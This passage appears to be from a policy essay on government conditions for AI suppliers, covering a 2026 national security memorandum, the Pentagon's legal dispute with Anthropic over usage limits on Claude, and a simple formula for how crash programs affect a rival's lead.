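Safety requirements work best when the recipient needs the money. DARPA could make its speech contractors take a common test because it was paying them. A leading AI company would lose little by refusing a research grant that came with safety conditions.

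The June memorandum mainly sets conditions for companies that sell AI to the military and the intelligence agencies. Agencies must make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Other provisions offer companies help protecting their models, including from rivals who try to copy a model by training another on its answers.

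Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before agencies deploy a system. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms for companies, and says that the weapons update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

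### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can set conditions too, and in 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over two of them. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model.

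That fall the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause for every department contract for AI services. In a memo the same day, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he told senior officials that they needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

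In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using a law to compel Anthropic to provide its services because they were essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

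Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts, which have disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Lin pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with a company they called a potential saboteur, and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The following week a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

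On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical systems that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain what they can rely on. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk, because Lin found that the company could not access the military's systems.

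On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

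The dispute concerns purchases, not research grants, but it gives some indication of how much power each side has. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon's threat was powerful because it extended to the company's other customers. If the designation survives, other companies may accept terms they would have refused, or avoid defense work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of growing uncertainty for contractors, though CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and has an interest in the outcome.

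Anthropic's refusal probably had little effect on what the military can do with AI, because a competitor was ready to replace it. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors. One supplier's limits on use, like one funder's withdrawal from a crowded field, probably change little because others can fill the gap. The limits would have a much larger effect if every leading company insisted on them, or if Congress wrote them into law.

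### Restraint and rivals

The usual objection to restraint in budgets or conditions is that it lets a rival take the lead. The June memorandum makes this argument for the United States. It says that competitors kept developing military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties while bureaucracy slowed the country, and it promises a "decisive and enduring" advantage over any adversary. Anthropic's supporters also appeal to rivalry. In Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials contend that the company's position strengthens America's lead.

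The objection is weak for ordinary research budgets. A year without the Pentagon's AI research money would shorten the American lead over China by only a few days, and Amodei puts that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. The objection is stronger for a crash program. If China gained 2.7 months from one and the United States did nothing, the American lead would shrink by between a quarter and a half.

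A visible program gives rivals a reason to start their own. Japan's Fifth Generation project led both the United States and Britain to start programs before anyone knew whether it would work. Research spending also tends to raise private research abroad, so other countries get part of the benefit even if their governments don't react.

Both arguments can be right, and a simple formula shows how they combine. Let G be the time a country gains from its own crash program and R the time its rival would gain from one. Let p be the chance that the rival starts a program if the country does, and q the chance that it starts one anyway. On average:

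Change in lead = G − (p − q) × R

Suppose that G and R are both 2.7 months, p is 80 percent and q is 30 percent. The program then extends the lead by 1.35 months on average, but brings the capability forward by the full 2.7. If the rival is certain to act in response and would not act otherwise, p is 100 percent and q is zero, so the lead doesn't change and both countries reach the capability sooner. If the rival has already decided whether to act, p and q are equal and the program adds the full 2.7 months to the lead.

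The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the rival would do anyway. Governments tend to assume the worst because a rival's secret program is hard to tell apart from no program. The June memorandum orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI. If they found no sign of a Chinese crash program, the case for starting an American one would be much weaker, and publicly announcing one would likely prompt China to start its own.
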